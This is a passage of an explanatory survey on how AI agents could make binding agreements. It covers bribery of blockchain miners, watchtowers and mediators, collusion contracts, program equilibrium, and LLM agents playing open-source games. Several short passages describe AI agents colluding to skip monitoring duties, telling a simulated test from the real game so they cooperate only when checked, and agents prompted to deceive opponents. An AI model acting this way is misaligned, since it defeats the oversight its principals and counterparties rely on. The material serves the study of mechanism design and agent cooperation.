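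The most Alice would pay in a bribe depends on when she offers it. If she plans the breach in advance, she would pay at most 3, because a successful theft gives her 7 and an honest closing gives her 4. Once her old state is on the blockchain, she would pay up to 7, because she would otherwise lose everything.

### The price of a miner

Miners normally confirm Bob's penalty transaction because it pays a fee. Alice can attach a much larger fee to the transaction that collects her money when the delay ends. A miner can earn that fee only if nobody has confirmed Bob's penalty first. Researchers call this timelock bribing.

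Let *f* be the fees in an ordinary block, *f*₁ the fees in a block that includes Bob's penalty, and *f*₂ the fees in the later block that includes Alice's bribe. A miner who finds a block during the delay can take *f*₁. Alternatively, the miner can leave the penalty out, take *f*, and hope to find the later block as well. If everyone else is also waiting, a miner with a share *s* of the network's computing power finds that later block with probability *s*. Waiting therefore pays when *s* × (*f*₂ − *f*) is more than *f*₁ − *f*. The smallest miner has the least to gain from waiting, so if *s* is the smallest miner's share, all rational miners wait when

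*f*₂ − *f* > (*f*₁ − *f*)/*s*.

*Bribe & Fork* (Avarikioti, Kędzior and colleagues, 2024) takes this condition from earlier work. If *f* is 1, *f*₁ is 11 and the smallest miner has 1% of the computing power, the bribe fee must exceed 1,001, about 91 times what the honest block pays.

The condition doesn't depend on the length of the delay. If every miner is waiting, nobody will confirm the penalty in block 10 or in block 140, so a longer delay gives Bob no extra protection. *MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) proved the same for a related type of contract, assuming that all miners are rational and plan ahead.

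Very small miners make the bribe expensive. If the smallest miner has one ten-thousandth of the total computing power and Bob's penalty adds 0.0001 bitcoin in fees, Alice must offer at least 1 bitcoin, which was more than ten times what an average Lightning channel held.

### Miners who take the fee today

A miner that small will probably never find the block that pays the bribe, so it may take the best fee available now. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) calls such miners myopic and includes them in its model. The length of the delay then matters, because each extra block gives a myopic miner another chance to confirm Bob's penalty.

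Under the framework, if myopic miners have 2% of the computing power, Lightning's 144-block window is safe as long as the bribe is less than about 36 times the honest fee. If they have 0.5%, the limit drops to about 4 times the fee. Both figures assume that two equally large miners share the rest, which is the worst case in which no miner has a majority.

A rough calculation shows where the 36 comes from. The chance that myopic miners with 2% of the mining power find none of 144 blocks is about 5.5%. A large miner with 49% then has about an even chance of finding the block with the bribe. Its overall chance of collecting is about 2.7%, so it needs an offer of roughly 37 times the fee it gives up.

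| Share of myopic miners | Share of each large miner | Chance that no myopic miner finds a block in the window | Largest safe bribe | Fee that protects Bob's claim to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 5.5% | 36 times the fee | 0.19 |
| 0.5% | 49.75% | 49% | 4 times the fee | 1.75 |

By the same calculation, doubling the window to two days would raise the multiples to more than 600 and about 8.

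The third column also shows the most that any bribe can achieve in this model, because a myopic miner who finds a block confirms the penalty no matter what Alice offers. With 2% myopic miners, Bob's penalty goes through at least 94.5% of the time. With 0.5%, that minimum falls to 51%. This is still enough to deter Alice when she holds 4, which requires 43%, but not when she has only 0.1 left, which requires 98.6%.

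Much therefore depends on a number that nobody knows well. Avarikioti and colleagues describe their estimates as crude. They used the shares of computing power that a public website labels "Other" and "Unknown". Their argument that two equal miners are the worst case is informal.

### A threat backed by a deposit

The framework assumes that miners can omit transactions but never reject one another's blocks. *Bribe & Fork* drops this assumption and shows that the bribe required is then much smaller.

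Each block builds on the one before it, so a large miner can threaten to ignore any block that contains Bob's penalty and build a rival branch. If the rival branch wins, whoever confirmed the penalty loses the reward for that block, which is normally far more than Bob's fee. Small miners therefore have a reason to leave the penalty out even if they expect none of Alice's money.

Such a threat isn't believable by itself, because carrying it out could cost the large miner its own rewards. The large miner therefore locks a deposit that it gets back only if Bob's penalty fails. Alice now needs to pay only the largest miner. With that miner's share written as *L* and the average fee for one transaction as *a*, the bribe is approximately

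(2*a* + 2(*f*₁ − *f*))/*L*.

If both fee terms are 0.0001 bitcoin and the largest miner has 20% of the computing power, the bribe is 0.002 bitcoin, compared with 1 bitcoin in the earlier example. Using data from 2022, Avarikioti and colleagues estimated that the cost could be as low as $125, with a temporary deposit of about $30,000. These figures are estimates based on fees and mining shares, not amounts that anyone has paid.

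### Letting miners punish the briber

Since miners respond to money, a contract can pay them to enforce it. *MAD-HTLC* was the first design to do so, according to Tsabary and colleagues. It modifies the hashed time-locked contract (HTLC), which Lightning uses for payments that pass through several channels. In an ordinary HTLC, Alice locks money that Bob can claim by revealing a secret before a deadline. After the deadline, she can take it back, so she has a reason to bribe miners to delay Bob's claim. Tsabary and colleagues found a payment channel in which a bribe of $2 could have brought in $25,000.

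In MAD-HTLC, Alice must reveal a secret of her own to take the money back, and any miner who knows both her secret and Bob's can seize it. This is meant to deter her from delaying Bob's claim to get a refund. Suppose she locks a payment of 10 and an extra deposit of 3. If she delays Bob's claim and then asks for a refund, both secrets are public and a miner takes all 13. Bob loses his 10 as well, which is why the name refers to mutual assured destruction.

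A miner may try to buy Alice's secret. If everyone is honest, Bob gets 10 and Alice gets her deposit of 3 back. But a miner could pay her 8 for the secret, seize the 13 and keep 5. Alice and the miner would each gain 5, and Bob would lose his 10. *4-Swap* (Singh and Mandal, 2025) credits Wadhwa and colleagues with identifying this "reverse bribery" in 2022.

Wadhwa and colleagues responded with a design called He-HTLC, which destroys the payment of 10 and lets the miner keep only the deposit of 3, so the miner can't offer Alice more than she would get by being honest. She also has to leave her secret exposed for several blocks before collecting a refund, so she can't escape by bribing a single miner.

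Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, found that miners can exploit this repair by bribing one another. They withhold Bob's claim until Alice, thinking he never made one, asks for her refund. One miner then takes her deposit and shares it with the others. Awathare's own design, DEMBA, does not let miners seize anything. Alice and Bob both put up collateral, and Bob can have the payment destroyed if Alice bribes miners to suppress his claim.

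Each repair so far has stopped the bribes its designers modelled but left others open. *4-Swap* still relies on the mutual destruction in MAD-HTLC, and Singh and Mandal say it doesn't cover reverse bribery. They list Rapidash as a design that does, but it needs six transactions instead of four and lets one party walk away after the other has locked its money. *Ark* (2026), a newer system for batching Bitcoin payments, is also vulnerable if miners are rational. Its operator could pay them to block a user's withdrawal until a deadline passes, then take the user's money. Its designers leave bribe-resistant versions to future work.

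CRAB, a payment channel design, uses a version of the same idea. Each party adds collateral that goes to the miner who confirms a penalty against them. If two miners each have half the computing power, the collateral must exceed half the channel's value, according to Avarikioti and colleagues. Alice and Bob would each have to add more than 5 to their channel of 10. If myopic miners have 2% of the power and the window is 144 blocks, the framework's multiple of 36 implies that about 0.28 each would be enough.

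### Paying for every block

On Ethereum, a single operator, the block proposer, decides what goes into each block, and a new proposer takes over every 12 seconds. *Price of Censorship* (Saraf, Kaklamanis et al., 2026) measures how much a briber must spend to keep a transaction out of one block, relative to the fee its sender pays. The ratio would be 1 if the proposer received the whole fee, but Ethereum destroys most of it and gives the proposer only a tip. At fee levels from early 2026, the ratio was about 0.09, so a briber could spend about 9 cents to keep out a transaction whose sender paid a $1 fee.

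Blocking a transaction with bribes is cheap for one block but not for a long dispute window, because the briber has to pay again for each block while the sender pays only once. A rollup's one-week window contains 50,400 blocks, so blocking the $1 transaction for the whole week would cost about $4,500. If the challenger raised the tip to $100, the bribes would cost about $5 million.

Bribery may still be worthwhile if the rollup holds $1 billion. A dispute can require the challenger to make many moves, and the briber only has to block enough of them for the challenger to run out of time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) models this contest as a series of rounds, one per block. The outcome depends on how many rounds there are, how many the challenger must win and how much each side can spend. When agent B sets the timelock on A's collateral, it should therefore consider how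 many blocks A would have to buy as well as how long B needs to respond.

### Outbidding a bribe to a watcher

A watchtower with no deposit is cheap to bribe because it risks only its future fees and its reputation, and Alice may be willing to pay up to 7. If the tower loses a deposit *D* whenever it ignores a breach, it would lose money by accepting a bribe smaller than *D*, so with a deposit above 7 the bribe would have to be larger than Alice is willing to pay.

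The deposit deters the tower less if Bob may never prove that the tower failed. If the tower expects him to prove it only half the time, the deposit must exceed 14. The deposit must also be reserved for this channel, unlike the shared deposit in Pisa.

The deposit can be split among several towers. Any one of them can stop the theft, so Alice has to bribe them all. Three towers with deposits of 2.5 each would cost her at least 7.5, provided that each tower decides for itself whether to take the money. Brick applies a similar rule to its committee of wardens.

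### Watchers who bind one another to be lazy

Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Diligence*, examine what happens when watchers make a plan together. In their system, watchtowers check an optimistic rollup and earn money for proving that they did the work:

1. Each watcher reruns a batch of transactions and calculates a hash of all the intermediate results.
2. It combines this hash with its own secret key to produce a number that looks random but that others can verify.
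3. If the number is low enough, the watcher wins a bounty and publishes its proof.
4. The other watchers check the proof against their own results. A watcher caught with a false one loses its stake.

A watcher can't copy another's proof, because each has a different key. In the main example, checking a batch costs 1 and each of the ten watchers has about a 20% chance of winning the bounty, so the bounty must exceed 5. Settling a dispute costs 100,000, so each watcher's stake must exceed 100,009 to cover the dispute and the rewards for the others. If the watchers act separately, each does best by checking, whatever the others do.

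But all ten could agree to use the same made-up hash. Their proofs would match, so nobody would object, and they would collect bounties without doing any work. The plan looks fragile, because any one of them could do the calculation honestly, expose the rest and earn a reward.

A second contract removes that temptation. Each watcher puts down a deposit, which it forfeits to the others if its proof doesn't use the made-up hash. If the deposit is above 18,514, following the plan becomes each watcher's best choice. That amount is less than a fifth of the stake meant to keep each watcher honest, and all the watchers get their deposits back if everyone follows the plan. The system now has two equilibria, one in which everyone checks and one in which nobody does, and the watchers earn more when nobody checks.

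This isn't limited to watchers, because a smart contract enforces a promise to neglect a duty just as well as a promise to perform it. The large miner in *Bribe & Fork* uses a deposit to make a threat believable, and a briber can lock a bribe in a contract so that the recipient doesn't have to trust the briber. Colluders may not even need to put money at stake. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) shows that a public list of willing members can be enough for a majority of a blockchain's operators to exclude the others and share the rewards those others would have earned, provided that they exclude too few to alarm the market. Three AI agents that B hires to watch A's dataset licence could collude without knowing or trusting one another if each locked a deposit that it would forfeit by reporting a second sale.

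### Paying a colluder to talk

Sheng and colleagues propose a reward for the first watcher who secretly submits the correct hash. The whistleblower keeps using the made-up hash in public, so the colluders' contract can't identify who defected. In the ten-watcher example, the reward must exceed 120,572 to cover the lost bounty, the dispute, the expected loss of stake and the work of checking. If every member expects someone to claim the reward, nobody has a reason to start colluding.

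The whistleblower's dealings must stay private. Otherwise, the colluders could write a clause that destroys all their deposits as soon as anyone reports them, and the whistleblower would lose money too. The watchers must also be independent, because a company that secretly runs all ten won't report itself.

The developers ran the system on an Ethereum test network with ten operators on three continents, but they built this version for watchers who don't collude. The trial measured computing costs and fees, but it couldn't show whether the whistleblower reward works.

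The stakes would also have to be larger in practice, because each should cover the value of the transactions at risk. Sheng and colleagues estimate that a bounty of 3 cents per batch would persuade a watcher to stake about $56,000 for a return of 6% a year. However, they count the cost of checking only for batches in which the watcher wins a bounty. If the watcher spends 0.6 cents checking every batch and has a 20% chance of winning 3 cents, it only breaks even and earns nothing on its stake. A bounty of about 5.4 cents would give the 6% return.

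### Mediators who see the private information

Bribing a miner or watcher leaves some evidence, because Bob's penalty transaction was available but never confirmed, whereas bribing a mediator who alone sees both sides' private information may leave none.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 10 for a dataset and the seller would accept as little as 4. Each tells the mediator its limit, and the mediator sets the price halfway between, at 7. If the buyer bribes the mediator to report the buyer's limit as 5, the price drops to 4.5. The buyer saves 2.5 and can share that with the mediator, while the price still looks plausible to the seller. Requiring a deposit from the mediator wouldn't help, because the seller has no evidence of cheating to submit to a contract.

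Mediators who vouch for agents' software have the same weakness, as Sun and colleagues warn. Agents may need such mediators because some training methods assume that each agent can see its opponents' parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, and companies will want to keep these secret. Agents could avoid the mediator by inferring their opponents' behaviour from observed actions, but they would lose some of the gains from cooperation.

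One remedy is for the mediator to attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed calculation on the inputs it received, without revealing those inputs. As of a 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues, such proofs could handle a language model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, but made it run 10 to 20 times slower. Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation, so if the buyer lies to the mediator about the most it would pay, the price will be unfair even though the mediator computed it correctly.

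### Mediators who decide the order

Some mediators can profit without a bribe. If agent B commits to buying a token for up to 10 while the price is 9, a block proposer who sees the order first can buy at 9 and sell to B at 10, leaving B with no gain from the trade. Blockchain researchers call this kind of profit maximal extractable value. Sun and colleagues give a similar example from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who has seen bids of 10 and 6 can add a fake bid of 9.99 and collect almost 4 more.

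Bidders can protect themselves by submitting only a hash of each bid and revealing the bids after bidding closes. The auctioneer then can't choose a fake bid to fit the real ones, but might still leave out a bid it dislikes.

Dividing the mediator's job among several parties makes bribery harder. Saraf and colleagues studied blocks built by many proposers at once, where a briber has to pay every proposer to keep a transaction out. With 49 proposers, the cost of bribery rises from 0.09 times what the sender pays to about 2.5 times. The result depends on how the proposers share fees. In the best arrangement tested, a proposer earns the tip only if no one else included the same transaction, so each proposer who takes a bribe makes including the transaction more valuable to the others.

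The calculation assumes that the briber pays for exclusion whether or not the attempt succeeds. Bribes that depend on success are generally cheaper. The calculation also assumes that the proposers don't collude. If all 49 act together, the briber is in effect dealing with a single proposer again.

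## Commitment games and program equilibrium

Penalties tie up money, and a cheater can bribe the people who are supposed to enforce them. Game theorists have studied what players could achieve if commitments were free and automatically binding. In the prisoner's dilemma, the natural commitment is "I cooperate if you do", but when both players make it, each player's action depends on the other's, so it is hard to say what they have committed to.

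### Why "I cooperate if you do" is circular

Suppose agents A and B each commit to doing whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these commitments, so the commitments don't determine which one occurs. If A instead commits to matching B while B commits to doing the opposite of A, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. The shops cannot both keep their promises, because each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's.

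The solution is to let each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each shop's promise would then refer to the price printed in the other's advertisement. Both print $500, so both sell at $450, and anyone who reads both advertisements can work this out.

### A prisoner's dilemma with lawyers

Kalai and colleagues apply the idea to a divorcing couple whose negotiation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can negotiate in person or hire a tough or flexible lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The table uses the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0) and lists the wife's first.

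| | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates in person | He is aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hires a flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| She hires a tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| She cooperates in person | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She is aggressive in person | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3, and a spouse who switches to anything else gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the couple negotiates only once. But both hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because neither spouse gains by switching alone.

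The lawyers are voluntary commitment devices because either spouse can choose not to use one. Kalai and colleagues also require that a device's action not depend on what an uncommitted player is about to do. A flexible lawyer therefore can't tell whether a spouse who comes without a lawyer will be cooperative or aggressive, and responds aggressively in both cases.

### How much commitment can achieve

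The general result is a folk theorem, a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff that the other player can force on them. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of voluntary devices that can support every feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get at least their minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1, so the stable outcomes include 3 each, 1 each and many unequal divisions. Patient players can reach the same payoffs without these devices if they play the game repeatedly, but with the devices they only need to play once.

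Some games also require a lottery. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Taking turns would give each an average of 5, but they play only once. If each decides independently at random, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each, which they reach when each fights with probability 5/8.

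They can do better by drawing lots together, which doesn't require a mediator who could be bribed. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. A gets the prize if the numbers match, and B gets it if they differ. As long as one player chooses at random, the other can't influence the odds.

The proof uses a more flexible version of this lottery. Each player submits a description of the odds they want, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the two numbers together determine the outcome. If they don't, both players take their fallback actions, each chosen to hold the other player to the minimum.

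The players therefore have to submit the same description. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand would let the players agree on a description. The theorem also assumes that devices bind, and Kalai and colleagues leave open which devices could exist in real life.

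### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs are an obvious candidate for a commitment device. In the game Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, two players each submit a program, which takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing only their own. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists versions of the idea going back to 1984.

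The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

The weakness of this approach is that the programs must match exactly, so one extra space in either would make both defect. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a similar example in episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). If one programmer writes "cooperate if the programs are equal, otherwise defect" and another writes "defect if they are different, otherwise cooperate", the two programs follow the same rule but defect against each other. AI companies could agree on a standard text, but an updated agent would still defect against one running last month's version.

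### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to how the other program behaves, regardless of how its code is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues proposed in 2014, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. It concerns a statement P and a formal system of proof. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The condition is demanding, because a formal system can't in general prove that its own proofs are reliable. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

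1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. P is then true.
3. The formal system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Actual programs can't search forever. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided that both limits are high enough, though they can differ. What the programs search for matters more, because if each searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected on finding one, the same argument would lead both to defect.

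This repair suits short, transparent programs. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. That problem would apply to language models. Filan suggested treating proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other agent. Oesterheld agreed, but neither knew of a version of Löb's theorem for beliefs.

### Cooperation by simulation

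A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result. But if both programs did this, each would simulate the other endlessly. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability *e*, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and all the others copy it.

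A player who always defects against this program gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, so on average it earns

5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as *e* is below one half.

Defecting only occasionally is a harder test. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, it earns

1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*²

on average. Always cooperating is the best choice only if *e* is at most one third. With *e* at 0.4, for instance, an opponent that cooperates nine times in ten earns 3.01.

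A lower *e* also reduces what the program loses to a defector, but it lengthens the chain of simulations. Each run ends the chain with probability *e*, so the chain takes 1/*e* runs on average.

| *e* | What a constant defector earns | What the program earns against it | Average runs when two such programs meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

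If every run were a full language model session, a hundred runs could cost more than a small deal is worth. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that software could recognise the pattern and skip most of the runs.

Oesterheld's program behaves like tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, except that the rounds are simulated. It also cooperates with some programs that use proofs, such as one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's move. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's.

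Simulation also works on opaque neural networks, since it only requires running them. But the opponent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. In the theory, the inputs look the same in both, but an AI agent might notice, for example, that the bank account in a simulation is fake.

Another objection, from Filan, is that the program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and so passes up a payoff of 5. Oesterheld replied that a seemingly naive opponent could be a test that another program is running. But Oesterheld guessed that about 30% of tournament entries don't work, and thought a program would do better by exploiting them.

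### Three or more players

With more players, a punishment may need several of them to act together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6.

If player 2 defects and nobody responds, player 2 gets 11. If only player 1 punishes, player 2 still gets 8. Player 2's payoff falls to 5, which is less than 6, only if player 3 also stops cooperating. Players 1 and 3 therefore have to agree that player 2 defected first.

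Oesterheld's original program doesn't work in this game. It would have to simulate both opponents, and each simulation would start nearly two more on average, so new simulations would start faster than old ones end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below *e*, a program acts at once. Otherwise it deletes that number and runs all the programs on the shortened list. Since the programs share the list, all the simulations stop at the first number below *e*.

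These programs can support any feasible outcome in which every player gets more than their minimum if the players have a shared list, but simulation can't always do so without one. For example, if Alice defects rarely and at random, one opponent's simulation may show her defecting while another's shows her cooperating, so only the first punishes her. The three-player example still works without a shared list because each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. For AI agents, recent blockchain data could serve as the shared list, though the operators who assemble blocks might be able to influence it.

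### Revealing a secret on condition

The results so far assume that everyone knows the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information and uses a war as an example of the problem this creates.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. The territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 or 0.3 from fighting. Country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that the army is strong. An offer of 0.3, which only a weak country 2 accepts, brings country 1 an average of 0.58, while an offer of 0.7 would leave it with 0.3. Country 1 therefore offers 0.3, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

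Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences that country 1 could attack. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the two countries go to war even though both would prefer a settlement.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 commits to admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and accept an agreed division. If the army proves strong, country 2 could get 0.8 and country 1 could get 0.2, which is 0.1 more for each than after a war.

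DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. Players can reach any feasible outcome that each of them, knowing their own secret, prefers to being punished by the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's program to carry out these commitments, so that the programs don't have to be exact copies.

Two agents trading a dataset could use the same method instead of a mediator. Each would reveal its price limit only to a program that also reveals its limit and splits the difference. The theorem requires that players can withhold a secret but can't falsify it. A principal that gives its agent a false limit would therefore distort the price, just as it would with a mediator.

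### Learning to cooperate without writing a program

Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players who can see each other's parameters. In the paper's simplest model, each player has one parameter, and raising it makes that player more likely to cooperate. Raising it also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, by an amount that depends on a coupling strength *γ*. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in whichever direction increases its own payoff.

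Suppose both start out cooperating half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a small increase in a player's own cooperation costs it 1.5 times the increase, while the same increase in the other's cooperation gains it 3.5 times as much. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when

3.5 × *γ* > 1.5,

which means that *γ* must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. Simulations of four standard games closely matched the predicted thresholds.

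Todorov and colleagues then let a small network learn the coupling as well. When the coupling started well above the threshold, the players reached cooperation. When it started at zero, they didn't reliably find it, although the network could represent it. Transparency may therefore fail to produce cooperation if nothing in training leads agents to use it. The model also assumes that each player has full access to the other's parameters, but one network would have difficulty interpreting the billions of parameters in another.

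### What language models do with each other's code

Source code is much easier to read than parameters, and language models can both read and write it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read it. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right for 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the comments and strategy names, and for 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably score higher.

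An agent deciding whether to trust a program needs to know more than the result of this test. The test classifies both a program that always cooperates and one that punishes defection as cooperative, but only the second gives its opponent a reason to cooperate.

In a second experiment, agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play for them. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches the agents read each other's previous program and rewrote their own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain a point for each coin they take, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's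 colour, the other player loses two points.

The agents clearly responded to each other. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found a link to the opponent's previous program in all but 9.9% of the later strategies. Agents with deceptive instructions wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent, but didn't earn much more than their opponents. Agents with cooperative instructions did slightly worse than the other two types.

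Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type would spread if more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, pure payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable.

These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium in a one-shot game, because each match lasted ten rounds and an agent could reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat.

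Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked on a similar idea at the same time in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They gave o4-mini one player's code and had it write a best response for the other player, using error messages and game scores to improve it. They repeated this, alternating between the two players. In three simple coordination games, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. In a harder game, which required two players to collect food together on a grid, some attempts came close to the best known score, but average performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

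The players in these games shared the same interests, so neither could gain by breaking a promise. The experiments show that a language model can adapt a program to its partner's code, but they don't show that reading code makes a selfish partner trustworthy.

### Showing code compared with posting a deposit

An agent that shows its code has to convince others that it is running that code and will keep running it until the deal is done. The others must also be able to work out what the code will do, whether by proof, simulation or reading it. If both conditions hold, nobody needs to lock up money or watch for a breach, because the program can't commit one.

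A penalty requires no insight into the agent, but the agreement has to meet the six conditions for a working penalty.

| | Showing code | Posting a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side must verify | Which code runs and how it will behave | That the money is locked and a breach would be provable |
| When someone has to check | Before the deal, and again if the code can change | Until the deposit is released |
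| Money locked up | None | More than a breach would gain, and more still if some breaches go unpunished |
| Whom a cheater could bribe | Whoever vouches for the code | The watcher or the enforcer |
| What the agent has to care about | Nothing, because the program acts as written | Losing the deposit |
| What the other side learns | Possibly the agent's whole strategy | The terms and the size of the deposit |

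Proving which code runs is the hardest part of the first column. The sealed processors that some watchtowers use can let outsiders verify the program inside. A smart contract goes further, because everyone can read its code and the whole network runs it, but the contract can bind only what happens on the blockchain. Cooper and colleagues list smart contracts among the things program games could model.

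In the example of the exclusive dataset licence, A could show B a program that never signs a second licence. A's principal could still use another program with the same key to sign one, or copy the file. Leskelä makes a similar point about agents that rebuild themselves to be transparent. Even if others can inspect every part of such an agent, it may have secretly changed its surroundings beforehand.

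A language model agent usually doesn't reveal its full code. Oesterheld described to Filan a case where one side knows the other's prompt but can't see the model's parameters, or can't learn much from them. B could run that prompt many times on the same model and see how often A's agent signs a second licence. If the agent did so in one run out of a thousand, a deposit could cover the remaining risk. B could accept a smaller deposit because of the tests, and the deposit would give A's principal a reason to show B the prompt it really uses.

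### Threats and the advantage of committing first

Game theorists usually welcome the folk theorems because they show that cooperation is possible. Oesterheld expressed "very mixed feelings" about them to Filan, since they also allow many bad outcomes.

Suppose A commits first in the prisoner's dilemma. Its program cooperates 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and always defects if it doesn't. B can read A's program before choosing its own. If B always cooperates, it gets 3 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.2. Any other choice gets B at most 1, so it cooperates. A then gets an average of 4.2. Their combined payoff is 5.4, compared with 6 from full cooperation, and A gets more than three quarters of that 5.4.

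In a Stackelberg game, one player commits and the other responds. Oesterheld describes this as one-way transparency, because only the second player sees the other's choice before acting. Being readable can therefore be an advantage, but it also gives both agents a reason to rush to commit. If A and B each commit to demanding full cooperation before seeing the other's program, neither demand is met and both programs defect. Each agent then gets 1, the same as without commitments.

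Deposits can also back threats. A could lock up money that it loses unless it punishes B for refusing a bad deal, much as a large miner can use a deposit to threaten smaller ones.

Leskelä expects threats to be harder to make credible than promises when verification takes effort on both sides, because a trading partner has a reason to help verify a promise, while the target of a threat may refuse to help. Simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, because outsiders can easily see how they work. Leskelä thinks they suit destructive threats but may be too crude for complex trade contracts. A deposit in a public smart contract is close to such a mechanism, since B can verify the deposit in seconds, whether or not B wants to.

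B's best defence is to commit before A does, for example by pledging to reject any deal that gives it less than half the gain. Oesterheld compares a government's policy of not negotiating with terrorists to a line in its source code. The defence works only if A learns of it before making its own commitment. The commitment must also allow for honest disagreement, because two agents with slightly different ideas of a fair half would otherwise reject each other's offers.

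Revealing less about the programs might also help. Oesterheld and colleagues studied players who see only a signal of how similar they are to each other. Under some conditions, this signal is enough to support cooperation without also making the bad outcomes stable, because one player can't demand that the other's program always cooperate without being able to read it.

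## Do AI agents respond to contracts and penalties?

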